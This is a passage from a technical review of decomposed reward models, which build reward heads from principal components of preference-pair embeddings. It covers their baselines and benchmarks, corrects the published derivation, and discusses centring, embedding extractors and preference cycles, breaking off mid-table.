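The first two backbones had already learned from preference data, so the claim that a DRM needs no additional training applies only to its heads. The Gemma-2B backbone may even have been trained on the same data that the DRM decomposes. Luo and colleagues don't name the version they used, but a model card by the Hugging Face user Ray2333, *Gemma 2B rewardmodel baseline*, describes a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same mixture. It scores 73.7 on RewardBench, close to the 73.3 that Luo and colleagues report for their single head. The same user's *GRM-Gemma-2B-sftreg*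 also lists the mixture. If the backbone was one of these models, its training had already pushed apart the embeddings of chosen and rejected responses in the pairs that the DRM uses.

### The baselines

The single-head baseline is an ordinary reward model with a fixed backbone. It is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same embeddings and data.

The shared-base ensemble comes from Lee and colleagues. It trains many heads at once on the same pairs, and the difficulty is to stop them from all learning the same function. Each head's output is therefore the sum of two parts, one that training adjusts and one that stays fixed at random initial values:

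$$f_i(x,y) = f_i^{\text{fixed}}(x,y) + f_i^{\text{learned}}(x,y).$$

During training, each learned part has to compensate for a different fixed part. This is meant to make the heads agree on the training data but differ on new data. Lee and colleagues made both parts small neural networks, and 100 such heads added 550,000 parameters to Gemma-2B, or 0.03% of its size. They note that nothing guarantees the heads will stay different, whereas the DRM's components are orthogonal by construction.

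The last two baselines use heads with random entries, drawn from either a uniform or a Gaussian distribution, and scaled to length one. They are a serious test because 100 random heads in 2,048 dimensions are almost orthogonal, with the cosine between two of them typically only about 0.02 in size. If the DRM did no better than random heads, its advantage over a single head would come from having many different directions, and the principal components would add nothing.

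The two kinds of random head should also perform about equally well, at least if the uniform numbers are symmetric around zero, because their directions then have nearly the same distribution in a space this large. A big gap between them would suggest that the results depend heavily on which random heads the researchers drew.

Luo and colleagues limit every multi-head method to 100 heads and use a few labelled pairs from the test category to set each method's weights. The single head doesn't use these pairs, so a DRM that beats it may be benefiting from the extra labels as well as from better heads. The random heads are a fairer comparison because they use the labels too.

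### The two benchmarks

RewardBench contains 2,985 preference pairs from 22 smaller test sets. Luo and colleagues report results for its four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. These are mostly different kinds of task, such as judging code or recognising when to refuse a request, so adapting a model to one of them isn't quite the same as adapting it to a person's taste.

The other benchmark, Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), is closer to the problem of conflicting tastes. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built it so that the ranking of each pair of responses reverses between two sensible criteria. One prompt asks for a short essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response covers nutrition and history, and the second covers the economics of the food industry. The better response depends on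 whether the reader wants verified facts about the food or an analysis of its economic impact.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote criteria from 40 categories and both responses for each prompt, then checked the results against a list of requirements. The final dataset has 10,167 pairs of responses for training and 1,000 for testing. In a blind check of 100 samples, people who were given the criterion agreed with the labels 97% of the time. Existing reward models scored about 87% with the criterion and 51% to 52%, close to chance, without it. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in working out what the user wants. In the DRM experiments, that information has to come from the few labelled pairs.

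Luo and colleagues kept five categories: user-friendliness, narrative quality, linguistic creativity, scientific rigour and humour. They dropped the others, which had too few test items. Each category stands in for one user, though not a perfectly consistent one. Pitis and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to make each criterion much more specific than its category and to avoid superficial criteria such as level of detail. Because the criteria are so specific, two items under "user-friendliness" may reward quite different things. The competing criterion also usually comes from a different category, so the rejected response does well by some other standard.

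Selecting five categories also breaks the balance of the original test. In the full dataset, each pair of responses appears under two opposing criteria, so a model that ignores the criteria gets about half the items right. In the smaller version, the opposing item often belongs to a category that Luo and colleagues dropped. A single fixed head can then score far above or below 50% on a category because the kind of response it generally scores higher happens to fit or violate that criterion. Scores on the five categories should therefore be compared with the baselines' scores rather than 50%.

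RPR also has some overlap with the training data. All its prompts come from UltraFeedback, which is part of the mixture that Luo and colleagues used to compute their components. But the responses are new, and the overlap applies equally to the heads trained on that mixture, so it probably doesn't explain much of any difference between them and the DRM. A more basic limitation is that a language model invented the preferences, and Pitis and colleagues warn that these may not match those of real users.

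The five subsets are also small. Luo and colleagues say each has over 80 items, and their reported accuracies are consistent with roughly 80 to 104. For a head that gets 80% of 84 items right, the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points. Differences of a few points on a single category could easily be due to chance, but gaps of 20 points or more are much harder to explain that way.

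## Why a principal component might or might not track a preference

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the differences between responses vary most, but a reward head has to point towards what people prefer. Luo and colleagues give a short derivation connecting the two and caution that the relationship is "approximate rather than exact". Checking the published equations suggests an even weaker link, because one constant has the wrong sign for the argument. The same calculation shows where the information about people's choices is, which helps explain how principal components could still make good heads.

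### The published derivation

The starting point is the Bradley-Terry objective for a head of length one, applied to embedding differences that average to zero:

$$\max_w\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(w\cdot z)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w\rVert^2 = 1.$$

Luo and colleagues then swap the constraint for a penalty on length, with $\lambda > 0$, and take the gradient:

$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(w\cdot z)\big] - \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla J(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(w\cdot z))\,z\big] - 2\lambda w.$$

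When the score gaps $w\cdot z$ are small, the logistic curve is nearly straight, so they write $1-\sigma(t) \approx \tfrac12 + ct$ for some constant $c$. The $\tfrac12$ multiplies the average of $z$, which is zero, and drops out. What remains is $c\,\Sigma w - 2\lambda w$. Setting it to zero gives

$$\Sigma w = \frac{2\lambda}{c}\,w,$$

which has the form of the eigenvector equation. They conclude that, under certain conditions, the learned preference direction lines up with an eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

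The derivation doesn't give a value for $c$. The logistic function has a slope of ¼ at zero, so $1-\sigma(t) \approx \tfrac12 - \tfrac{t}{4}$ and $c = -\tfrac14$. The last equation then becomes $\Sigma w = -8\lambda w$, which requires a negative eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are variances and can't be negative, so the only solution is $w = 0$.

This conclusion holds without the approximation. At $w=0$ every $1-\sigma(w\cdot z)$ equals exactly ½, so the gradient is half the average of $z$, which is zero for centred data. Because $J$ is strictly concave, $w=0$ is its only maximum. A regularised head trained on centred differences would therefore score every response zero, however strongly people agreed. An ordinary single head avoids this problem because it is trained on the raw differences.

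It is possible to rescue the eigenvector equation by keeping the constraint on length instead of the penalty. Then $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which can be negative, and every eigenvector satisfies the equation. But the objective still has to pick one of them. For small gaps and centred data it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(w\cdot z)\big] \approx -\log 2 - \tfrac18\, w^\top\Sigma w,$$

which is largest where the variance is smallest. The best head is the last principal component, and the first is the worst.

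This follows from centring, which balances the positive and negative gaps along any direction. A wrong gap raises the loss more than a right gap of the same size lowers it. A right gap of 3 and a wrong gap of 3 give an average loss of 1.55, compared with 0.69 for a tie. A head that can't shrink to zero therefore does best by keeping its gaps small.

### The choices enter through the mean

An identity for the logistic function makes the role of the choices explicit. Since $\log\sigma(t) = \tfrac{t}{2} - \log(e^{t/2}+e^{-t/2})$, the objective for raw differences with mean $\mu$ is

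$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(w\cdot z)\big] = \tfrac12\, w\cdot\mu \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(e^{w\cdot z/2}+e^{-w\cdot z/2}\big)\big].$$

Reversing someone's choice turns $z$ into $-z$, which leaves the last term unchanged. For a given set of response pairs, a linear Bradley-Terry head can therefore learn from the choices only through $\mu$, the average difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses. This holds exactly for gaps of any size. Centring sets $\mu$ to zero, which removes the only term that favours heads that agree with people's choices.

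Without centring, the small-gap approximation gives a useful answer. The gradient becomes $\tfrac12\mu - \tfrac14 Mw - 2\lambda w$, where $M$ is the average of $zz^\top$, and setting it to zero gives

$$w \approx 2\,(M+8\lambda I)^{-1}\mu .$$

In the four-pair example about detail and warmth, $\mu$ is (1.25, 1.25). With $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula gives a head of about (0.50, 0.50), while solving the full problem numerically gives about (0.70, 0.70). The approximate head is too short but points in the right direction, and only the direction affects rankings.

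If the penalty is strong, $8\lambda I$ swamps $M$ and the head simply points along $\mu$. If it is weak, the spread of the data matters as well. Because $M$ and $\Sigma$ differ only by $\mu\mu^\top$, the direction can be written in terms of the decomposed reward model's own heads:

$$w \;\propto\; \sum_{j} \frac{w_j\cdot\mu}{v_j+8\lambda}\; w_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is the eigenvalue of component $w_j$. The numerator is the average amount by which head $j$ scores the chosen response above the rejected one. The variance is in the denominator, so for a given average gap, a high-variance component gets less weight. Ranking the heads by eigenvalue uses the denominator and ignores the numerator.

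Researchers who steer language models face the same choice between the mean and the first component. They add a steering vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards some behaviour, and they usually derive the vector from pairs of texts that do and don't show that behaviour. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares vectors computed as the mean of the differences, as their first principal component, and from a trained classifier. It starts with an ideal case in which every difference equals the same vector $v^*$. The mean recovers $v^*$ exactly, but the first principal component is undefined because identical differences have no variance. Without centring, $M$ would equal $v^*v^{*\top}$, and the first component would be its leading eigenvector, $v^*$.

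Im and Li then tested the vectors on Llama-7B-Chat with multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusal and corrigibility. The mean gave the highest accuracy on all seven. On refusal it scored 90%, against 80% for the classifier and 64% for the first component; on corrigibility the scores were 90%, 82% and 68%. In a plot of the corrigibility data, the positive and negative examples differed along a direction nearly orthogonal to the first component. Im and Li also prove that the mean is optimal, but this is weaker evidence than the experiments because their objective is average squared distance, which a mean minimises by definition. Steering a model is a different task from ranking two responses, but these pairs were built to differ in one behaviour, which ought to favour principal components more than a broad mixture of chat data does.

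### How much centring matters

scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.PCA* centres its input, according to its documentation, so the procedure that Luo and colleagues describe removes the mean. It is unconfirmed whether the code released with the paper does too, since it could, for instance, compute the eigenvectors of $M$ directly.

In the four-pair example, centring moved the consensus head $w_1$ from first place to second, behind the disagreement head $w_2$. Its effect on the Bradley-Terry loss is just as large.

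| Head | Average squared gap, raw data | Loss, raw data | Variance after centring | Loss after centring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $w_1$ (detail plus warmth) | 4.25 | 0.23 | 1.125 | 0.83 |
| $-w_1$ | 4.25 | 2.00 | 1.125 | 0.83 |
| $w_2$ or $-w_2$ (detail against warmth) | 3.25 | 1.05 | 3.25 | 1.05 |
| Zero vector | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

On the raw data, $w_1$ ranks every pair correctly and has a much lower loss than $-w_1$, which ranks every pair wrongly. After centring, the two have the same loss, and the zero vector has a lower loss than either. Among heads of length one, the direction with less variance now has the lowest loss, as the corrected derivation predicts.

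The example exaggerates how much centring would remove from real data, because its users all agree about $w_1$. If a head's gaps have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, centring removes a fraction $m^2/(m^2+s^2)$ of their average square. For $w_1$ this is 74%. If the gaps are normally distributed and the head ranks 75% of pairs correctly, $m$ is about $0.67s$ and centring removes only 31%. If the head ranks 60% correctly, centring removes 6%. People's choices are noisy enough that even for a good preference direction, most of the average square remains after centring.

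The effect of centring on the list of components is also limited. The $k$-th eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ always lies between the $k$-th and the $(k+1)$-th eigenvalues of $M$, so no eigenvalue falls by more than one place. With 50 components, that is a small change overall, but the direction most at risk of dropping out is the one closest to what people agree on.

Leaving out the centring wouldn't guarantee a preference direction either. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, examine a common belief that the first component of uncentred data is the direction of the mean. They prove that the centred and uncentred analyses give the same directions if the first centred component is parallel to the mean. In the four-pair example, the mean is parallel to the second centred component, so the two analyses give the same directions in swapped order. In general, the mean is not parallel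 to any of the centred components, and centring also rotates the components.

In the uncentred case, the order of the components depends on the size of the mean relative to everything else. If the gaps of the head that ranks 75% of pairs correctly have a standard deviation of 1, their average square is about 1.45. A direction unrelated to anyone's choices, with a standard deviation of 1.3, has an average square of 1.69 and comes first.

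### Measurable and expressed preferences

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the features that vary between the two responses in a pair, from its expressed preferences, which are the features that predict which response people choose. If both responses to every prompt reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional values, the dataset can't show which values the annotators prefer. If the responses differ in this way, the preference is measurable, but the annotators may not care about the difference.

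Movva and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to find measurable preferences from the response pairs alone, then regress the choices on the resulting features to find expressed preferences. The two can differ. In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries, responses that emphasise sustainability and responses that make the answer depend on the reader's circumstances are about equally common, at 13% and 12%. With length held constant, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 percentage points, while the other feature raises it by one. Frequency is only a rough proxy for variance in an embedding, but an analysis based on frequency alone would treat these two features as about equally important.

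Principal components capture measurable differences between responses. The matrix $M$ contains no information about people's choices, because $zz^\top$ is the same for $z$ and $-z$. The choices affect $\Sigma$ only through the subtraction of $\mu\mu^\top$, which lowers the variance along the direction that people prefer on average. If all 550,000 choices in Luo and colleagues' data were replaced with coin flips, the mean would shrink almost to zero, $\Sigma$ would become nearly identical to $M$, and the method would return the components of $M$. Those heads would differ from the published ones only because of centring.

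Researchers could test this with little compute by shuffling the choices, recomputing the heads and repeating the benchmarks. The random-head baselines don't test it, because they replace the components rather than shuffle the choices. If the heads from shuffled choices did equally well, developers could compute heads from pairs of responses that nobody had compared, and would need people's choices only to set the weights.

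*From Weights to Words* (2026), which concerns expressing preference models in natural language, already uses the matrix this way. It evaluates a set of preference dimensions by computing the average of $\delta\delta^\top$, where $\delta$ is the difference between two options drawn from a chosen distribution of pairs. Principal components then give the upper bound on how much of this variation any set of the same size can capture. They cover the differences between options as efficiently as possible, but someone still has to find out which of those differences people care about.

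How responses differ depends heavily on who or what wrote them. Movva and colleagues compare Community Alignment with PRISM, another dataset whose annotators were told to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses were sampled independently from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's responses differ more in topic, because they come from one model asked for four answers with diverse values. The two datasets' principal components would probably differ for the same reason, even before annotators chose which responses they preferred.

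One advantage of ignoring the choices is that a component can pick out an attribute even when people disagree about whether they want it. Movva and colleagues found that HH-RLHF's annotators prefer responses that deflect unethical requests, whereas the strongest preference among users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, is against refusals. If a developer pools such data, the opposing choices partly cancel in a Bradley-Terry fit, as they did for the detail and terse groups, but a component can still pick out the refusal axis.

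### Why the heads can still work

The corrected derivation removes the theoretical reason to expect a high-variance direction to be a good reward, though such a direction could still be one. A weighted sum of the 50 retained components can also still come close to the Bradley-Terry head if the head's direction lies mostly in their span.

The method can also use people's choices after the components are fixed, at minimum to set a component's sign. The steering software described in *EasySteer* (2025) computes the first component of the differences, then flips it if the positive examples have a lower average projection than the negative ones. This is equivalent to checking the sign of $w_j\cdot\mu$. The software also has a variant that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both embeddings in the pair. This turns every pair into $z/2$ and $-z/2$, which gives the same components as adding $-z$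 to the dataset for every $z$. A developer of reward heads could combine the midpoint subtraction with the sign check to obtain uncentred components that point towards the majority's choices.

A reward model with a single direction can't represent users with opposite tastes if everyone's weight on it must have the same sign. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 60 synthetic users. On 37% of the distinct response pairs, at least two users made opposite choices. A model with one shared direction and only non-negative weights was 50.9% accurate, and letting the weights take either sign raised this to 89.0%. Two directions with non-negative weights reached 88.8%, as expected if the second direction can act as the negative of the first. The negative heads in a decomposed reward model provide the same flexibility.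 The researchers fitted these directions to choices, so the result shows the value of allowing either sign, not the value of principal components.

The first component does well on its own, so signs and weights don't fully explain the results. On RewardBench, its accuracy was 0.735 with Gemma-2B-RM and 0.869 with Llama3-8B-RM, compared with 0.733 and 0.862 for trained single heads. On RPR, it was 0.735 and 0.839, compared with 0.714 and 0.853. Sun and van der Schaar therefore describe the first head as aligned with the majority's preference. The derivation gives no reason to expect this alignment, so the explanation may lie in the embeddings.

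A reward model's embeddings may vary most along the direction that its own training rewarded. Let $z$ be the chosen embedding minus the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss has the gradient $-(1-\sigma(w\cdot z))\,w$ with respect to $z$, so if the head $w$ stays roughly fixed while the language model trains, each step tends to push the two embeddings apart along $w$. The size of the push differs from pair to pair, so it should increase the variance of the differences along $w$ as well as shift their mean, and centring removes only the shift. In that case, the first component would track preference because earlier training on people's choices had already shaped the embeddings.

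Studies of networks trained to predict numbers support this. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) reports that when such a network has one target, its last-layer features collapse onto their first principal component and onto the line of the final weight vector. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) found that features in earlier layers also collapse into a subspace with the same dimension as the target. But these networks learned from numerical targets rather than choices, and the 2024 paper shows that the collapse disappears without regularisation. Full collapse would also be a problem for a decomposed reward model, because it would leave only one useful component. The hypothesis requires a backbone whose features training has made vary most along one direction, while still varying along others.

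Some evidence suggests that reward models do keep other useful directions. Eldagla and colleagues froze the embeddings of an 8B Skywork reward model and fitted one new direction to the choices in Community Alignment. The new direction ranked about 67% of held-out pairs correctly, three percentage points more than the model's own head. It may have done better because these annotators differ from the people whose choices trained the reward model. Either way, the embeddings held information about preferences that the model's own head did not use.

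Similar accuracy also doesn't prove that Luo and colleagues' first component and the backbone's trained head point the same way, since two quite different directions can each rank 73% of pairs correctly. Measuring the angle between them would be a more direct test. Another test would be to change the backbone. If the hypothesis is right, the first component should make a worse reward head when the embeddings come from an ordinary chat model not trained to score responses.

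## Which model supplies the embeddings

A reward head can use only the information in the feature extractor's embedding. If two responses have the same embedding, the embedding difference $z$ is zero and every head gives them the same score. The extractor therefore limits which responses a decomposed reward model (DRM) can score differently, no matter how many preference pairs are used to compute its components.

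In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) showed how much a frozen model's embeddings can limit accuracy. They froze gemma-2B-it, a small chat model, and trained a head on preference pairs from the large Unified-Feedback collection. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 63.9% with 40,000 training pairs and 63.8% with 400,000. When they trained the language model as well, the same increase in data raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.1%. Their head was nonlinear, so the frozen model's low accuracy wasn't simply due to the limits of a linear head.

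Whether freezing the embedding model hurts performance depends on the preference. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared small models trained on frozen Gemma-2B embeddings with reward models fine-tuned from Gemma-2B. They simulated annotators with error rates from about 5% to 45% by adding noise to an existing reward model's scores. The small models consistently matched fine-tuning on harmlessness, but on helpfulness fine-tuning did better and gained more from extra or cleaner labels. The small models performed best relative to fine-tuning when labels were few or very noisy.

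Training and evaluating a three-layer network on the embeddings took 28 seconds on a CPU, compared with 4,755 seconds on a GPU for the fine-tuned Gemma-2B. If the same language model writes the responses and supplies the embeddings, it produces the embeddings as it writes, so they require no extra computation.

### A chat model in place of a reward model

The table compares Luo and colleagues' results for the chat model gemma-2-9b-it and for Gemma-2B-RM, the smaller of their two reward models. The random heads are the uniform kind.

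| Backbone | Benchmark | Single head | Random heads | DRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemma-2-9b-it (chat model) | RewardBench | 0.759 | 0.770 | 0.830 |
| gemma-2-9b-it (chat model) | RPR | 0.746 | 0.630 | 0.796 |
| Gemma-2B-RM (reward model) | RewardBench | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.814 |
| Gemma-2B-RM (reward model) | RPR | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.900 |

With the chat model, the DRM beats the single head by 9.4% on RewardBench and 6.7% on RPR. Luo and colleagues report these gains as 7.8% and 26%, but those are the gains over the random heads (0.830 against 0.770 on RewardBench, and 0.796 against 0.630 on RPR).

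Luo and colleagues conclude that reward models are the more effective embedding extractors. The results for their larger reward model, Llama3-8B-RM, support this, with its DRM scoring 0.885 on RewardBench and 0.931 on RPR. The results for Gemma-2B-RM are mixed, as its DRM beats the chat model's by 10 points on RPR but trails it by nearly 2 points on RewardBench.

The two backbones differ in more than reward training. The chat model has three to four times as many parameters and comes from a newer generation of Gemma. Its embeddings have 3,584 coordinates instead of 2,048, so 50 components span a smaller share of the space. A cleaner experiment would compute components from one language model before and after reward training.

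The RPR scores give some indication of what reward training changes. A single trained head does slightly better on the chat model than on Gemma-2B-RM, so the chat model's embeddings don't lack information about the average preference. But random heads, weighted with a few labelled pairs, score 0.848 on the reward model and only 0.630 on the chat model. Even Gaussian random heads score 0.771 on the reward model. One explanation is that a reward model's embeddings differ largely along directions that matter to people, so many arbitrary heads pick up something useful. A chat model's embeddings are also used to predict the next word, and much of their variation may have nothing to do with quality.

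This fits the hypothesis that reward training makes the first component track preference. It is not a direct test, because Luo and colleagues report the chat model's accuracy for the weighted combination of heads but not for the first component alone.

### Reward training that keeps other features

Yang and colleagues argue that training a reward model can also distort the pretrained features, because the reward head starts with random weights, and that this distortion reduces accuracy on data unlike the training set.

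Their remedy is to keep the original output layer, which predicts words, alongside the reward head. Both layers use the same hidden states, and training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. In the version that worked most reliably, the second term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\big),$$

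where $\pi(y^+\mid x)$ is the probability that the model would write the chosen response and $\beta$ is a constant. The hidden states therefore have to remain good enough for generating text while they also become useful for scoring it.

| Reward model from gemma-2B-it, 400,000 pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
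| Fine-tuned with the text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The improvement is small on Unified-Feedback, the source of the training data, and larger on HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With only 40,000 training pairs, the text loss raised the HHH-Alignment score from 70.3 to 78.7.

A regularised reward model looks like a good backbone for a DRM, because the text loss makes training less likely to collapse the embeddings onto one direction. Nobody seems to have checked this by computing components for otherwise identical models with and without the text loss.

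Luo and colleagues may have used a regularised model already, since they credit their two reward models to Yang and colleagues. Ray2333 reports a RewardBench average of 75.3 for the regularised Gemma-2B model, 1.6 points above the ordinary one. The ordinary model's training data is also unclear, because Ray2333's repository page lists the dataset preference_700K, but the model card names a different mixture. The overlap between the backbone's training data and the DRM's data is therefore clearer for the regularised model.

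### General text embeddings and the prompt

The extractor can be an embedding model, which turns text into a vector for uses such as search, rather than a chat model or reward model. Movva and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to predict choices in several preference datasets. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Their sparse features scored 0.672 on average, achieving 84% of the embeddings' gain over guessing, which implies that the embeddings scored about 0.70. A reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.766, so the general embeddings captured most but not all of the predictable signal.

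Movva and colleagues also tried concatenating the two responses' embeddings instead of subtracting one from the other. The resulting classifier had twice as many inputs and made worse predictions. Subtraction builds in the symmetry between the two responses, which a classifier on concatenated embeddings has to learn from data.

They then embedded each response together with its prompt, but this didn't consistently improve prediction. They suggest this is because responses often reveal what the user asked for. For example, a response that begins by discussing a trip to Rome for under $1,000 shows both the destination and the budget.

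There are good reasons to include the prompt anyway. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that features of the prompt can be ignored only if their effect on the reward is additive:

$$r(x,y) = f_1(\text{response features}) + f_2(\text{prompt features}).$$

The second term is then the same for both responses and cancels. They argue that real preferences are rarely like this. In their example, a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing.

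The extractor has to process the prompt and response together and represent how well they fit, because which response is better can depend on the prompt. Suppose that conciseness runs from 0 to 10, the ideal is 8 for summaries and 4 for stories, and the reward is minus the squared distance from the ideal. If response A has a conciseness of 7 and response B has 4, A is better for a summary (−1 against −16) and B is better for a story (0 against −9). If the extractor embeds only the responses, $z$ is the same in both cases, so every linear head ranks the responses the same way for both prompts. Adding a separate embedding of the prompt doesn't help, because it cancels when one response's embedding is subtracted from the other's.

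Movva and colleagues filtered out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, so their data had few of the cases where embedding the prompt matters most. No extractor can encode whether "42" is correct without the question. A DRM meant for a broad mixture of tasks should therefore embed both the prompt and the response, as Luo and colleagues do.

### The last token and the choice of layer

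A language model produces a hidden state for every token at every layer, so a developer has to choose which one to use as the embedding. Developers usually choose a state from the last token. In models like Gemma and Llama, each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt and response.

The choice of layer is less settled. Luo and colleagues give the output of the penultimate layer as an example of a feature extractor and don't compare alternatives. That layer is a natural choice for a reward model, because reward training shapes the state that feeds directly into the head. In a chat model, however, the last layers prepare the next-token prediction, so an earlier layer may represent quality more clearly.

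In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared layers in three chat models. Their method trains a small head on a response's projections onto selected directions from a sparse autoencoder. The layer with the best average score on tests of safety and truthfulness was layer 13 of 26 for Gemma-2-2B-it and layer 31 of 42 for Gemma-2-9B-it, the chat model that Luo and colleagues also used. But Liu, Li and colleagues could test only layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model, because no other layers had public autoencoders, and they acknowledge that a better layer may exist. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they used layer 15 of 32.

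The layer seems to matter more than the exact directions, at least on these tests. With layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B-it, projections onto random directions were 93.0% accurate on one safety dataset, 88.0% on a set of adversarial prompts and 90.7% on truthfulness. The selected directions reached 94.4%, 90.2% and 93.6%, about the same as a head on the full hidden state, which reached 94.7%, 90.3% and 93.6%.

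Liu and colleagues trained and tested each head on one kind of data, so these high accuracies don't show that layer 31 would suit a broad mixture of preferences. They also chose layers for supervised heads, which can easily detect a preference that principal component analysis would miss because it accounts for little of the layer's variance. Still, their results suggest that a chat model may be able to score higher than gemma-2-9b-it did in Luo and colleagues' tests.

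### Distances between embeddings

Pairs of responses that are farther apart in embedding space have more influence on the heads. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) analyses this effect in ordinary Bradley-Terry training, where a pair's effect on the reward model depends on both how badly the model ranks it and how far apart the two embeddings are. A safe response and an unsafe one may be far apart because they differ greatly in style and content. A correct answer and a subtly wrong one may be so close together that the model learns little from the pair, even if it ranks them incorrectly.

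The distance between a pair's embeddings matters even more in principal component analysis than in training a linear head. For a linear head, the Bradley-Terry gradient from one pair has length $(1-\sigma(w\cdot z))\lVert z\rVert$, so if two pairs have the same margin $w\cdot z$ but one has embeddings ten times as far apart, that pair has ten times the influence. In the covariance matrix, each pair contributes $zz^\top$ (leaving centring aside), whose total variance is $\lVert z\rVert^2$. The same pair then has 100 times the influence, however well the heads already rank it. The leading components could therefore mostly describe large differences in style or subject, while differences in accuracy fall outside the top 50.

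Luo and colleagues normalise the features when they fit the weights to an adaptation set, so that examples with large features don't dominate the loss. They don't describe a similar step for the components. A developer could divide every $z$ by its length before computing the covariance matrix. This would give all pairs equal influence, but it would also amplify pairs whose responses barely differ, where the direction of $z$ may be mostly noise.

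### Richer embeddings and pooled choices

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) argues that richer embeddings involve a tradeoff when there is a single reward. A richer embedding separates more responses, but it can also expose patterns in people's combined choices that no single score can fit.

Their example has three responses to one prompt, with binary features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). In the pooled choices, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. An embedding that contains only the first feature can't distinguish A from C. Any reward built on it predicts an even split between them, which is wrong. An embedding with both features separates all three responses, but now the cycle causes trouble. To match the choices, each reward gap would have to be $\log 2$, so the gaps around the cycle would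 add up to $3\log 2$. The gaps from any reward add up to zero:

$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0.$$

To make this general, let $\bar p$ be the pooled probability of preferring one response to another, and let $\tilde p$ be its average over all pairs that the embedding can't tell apart. Let $\mathcal{L}^*$ be the loss of a predictor that knows every $\bar p$. The excess loss of a reward $r$ then splits exactly into two parts:

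$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\Vert\,\tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\Vert\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability is from another, and $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. The first part, the embedding loss, comes from merging different responses. The second, the agreement cost, comes from forcing the remaining preferences into one score.

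The main theorem gives a lower bound. For any reward whose predicted probabilities are no more extreme than $\tilde p$, and any margin $\delta$ between 0 and ½,

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* \;\ge\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar p-\tilde p)^2\big] + \tfrac12\,\ell_\delta^2\,\bar P_\delta, \qquad \ell_\delta=\log\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}.$$

$\bar P_\delta$ is the probability that three random responses form a cycle in which each preference has probability at least $\tfrac12+\delta$. It weights each cycle by the smallest $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$ among its three pairs. When an embedding gains coordinates without losing any, the first term can't rise. Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on $\bar P_\delta$ that can't fall.

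Still, adding coordinates to an embedding can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because a head can ignore them and reproduce any reward available on the smaller embedding. In the example, with pairs drawn at random, the second feature turns embedding loss into agreement cost, but the best excess loss is about 0.038 with either embedding.

Dong and colleagues nevertheless found that total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. They used synthetic choices and real preferences over jokes, types of sushi and chatbot responses, and embedded the real data with general sentence encoders. For the rewards they fitted directly, the richer embedding alone can't explain a rise in loss at higher dimensions. Gradient descent may have stopped before reaching the best fit. Extra coordinates can also cause overfitting when data is limited, but that is a different problem from cycles.

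They also examine whether training the embedding and reward together would find a good balance. In their model of this process, each round shifts the responses towards those with higher rewards. They prove that the process isn't guaranteed to reduce either embedding error or the frequency of cycles, and that it can settle only when all remaining responses have the same reward. These results apply to repeated rounds of optimisation, so they aren't an argument against fine-tuning a reward model once on a fixed dataset.

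The tradeoff also depends on pooling everyone's choices into one reward. Three equally large groups could produce the cycle even though each group has a consistent ranking. With both features in the embedding, a linear head can represent each group's ranking perfectly.

| Group's ranking | Head | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
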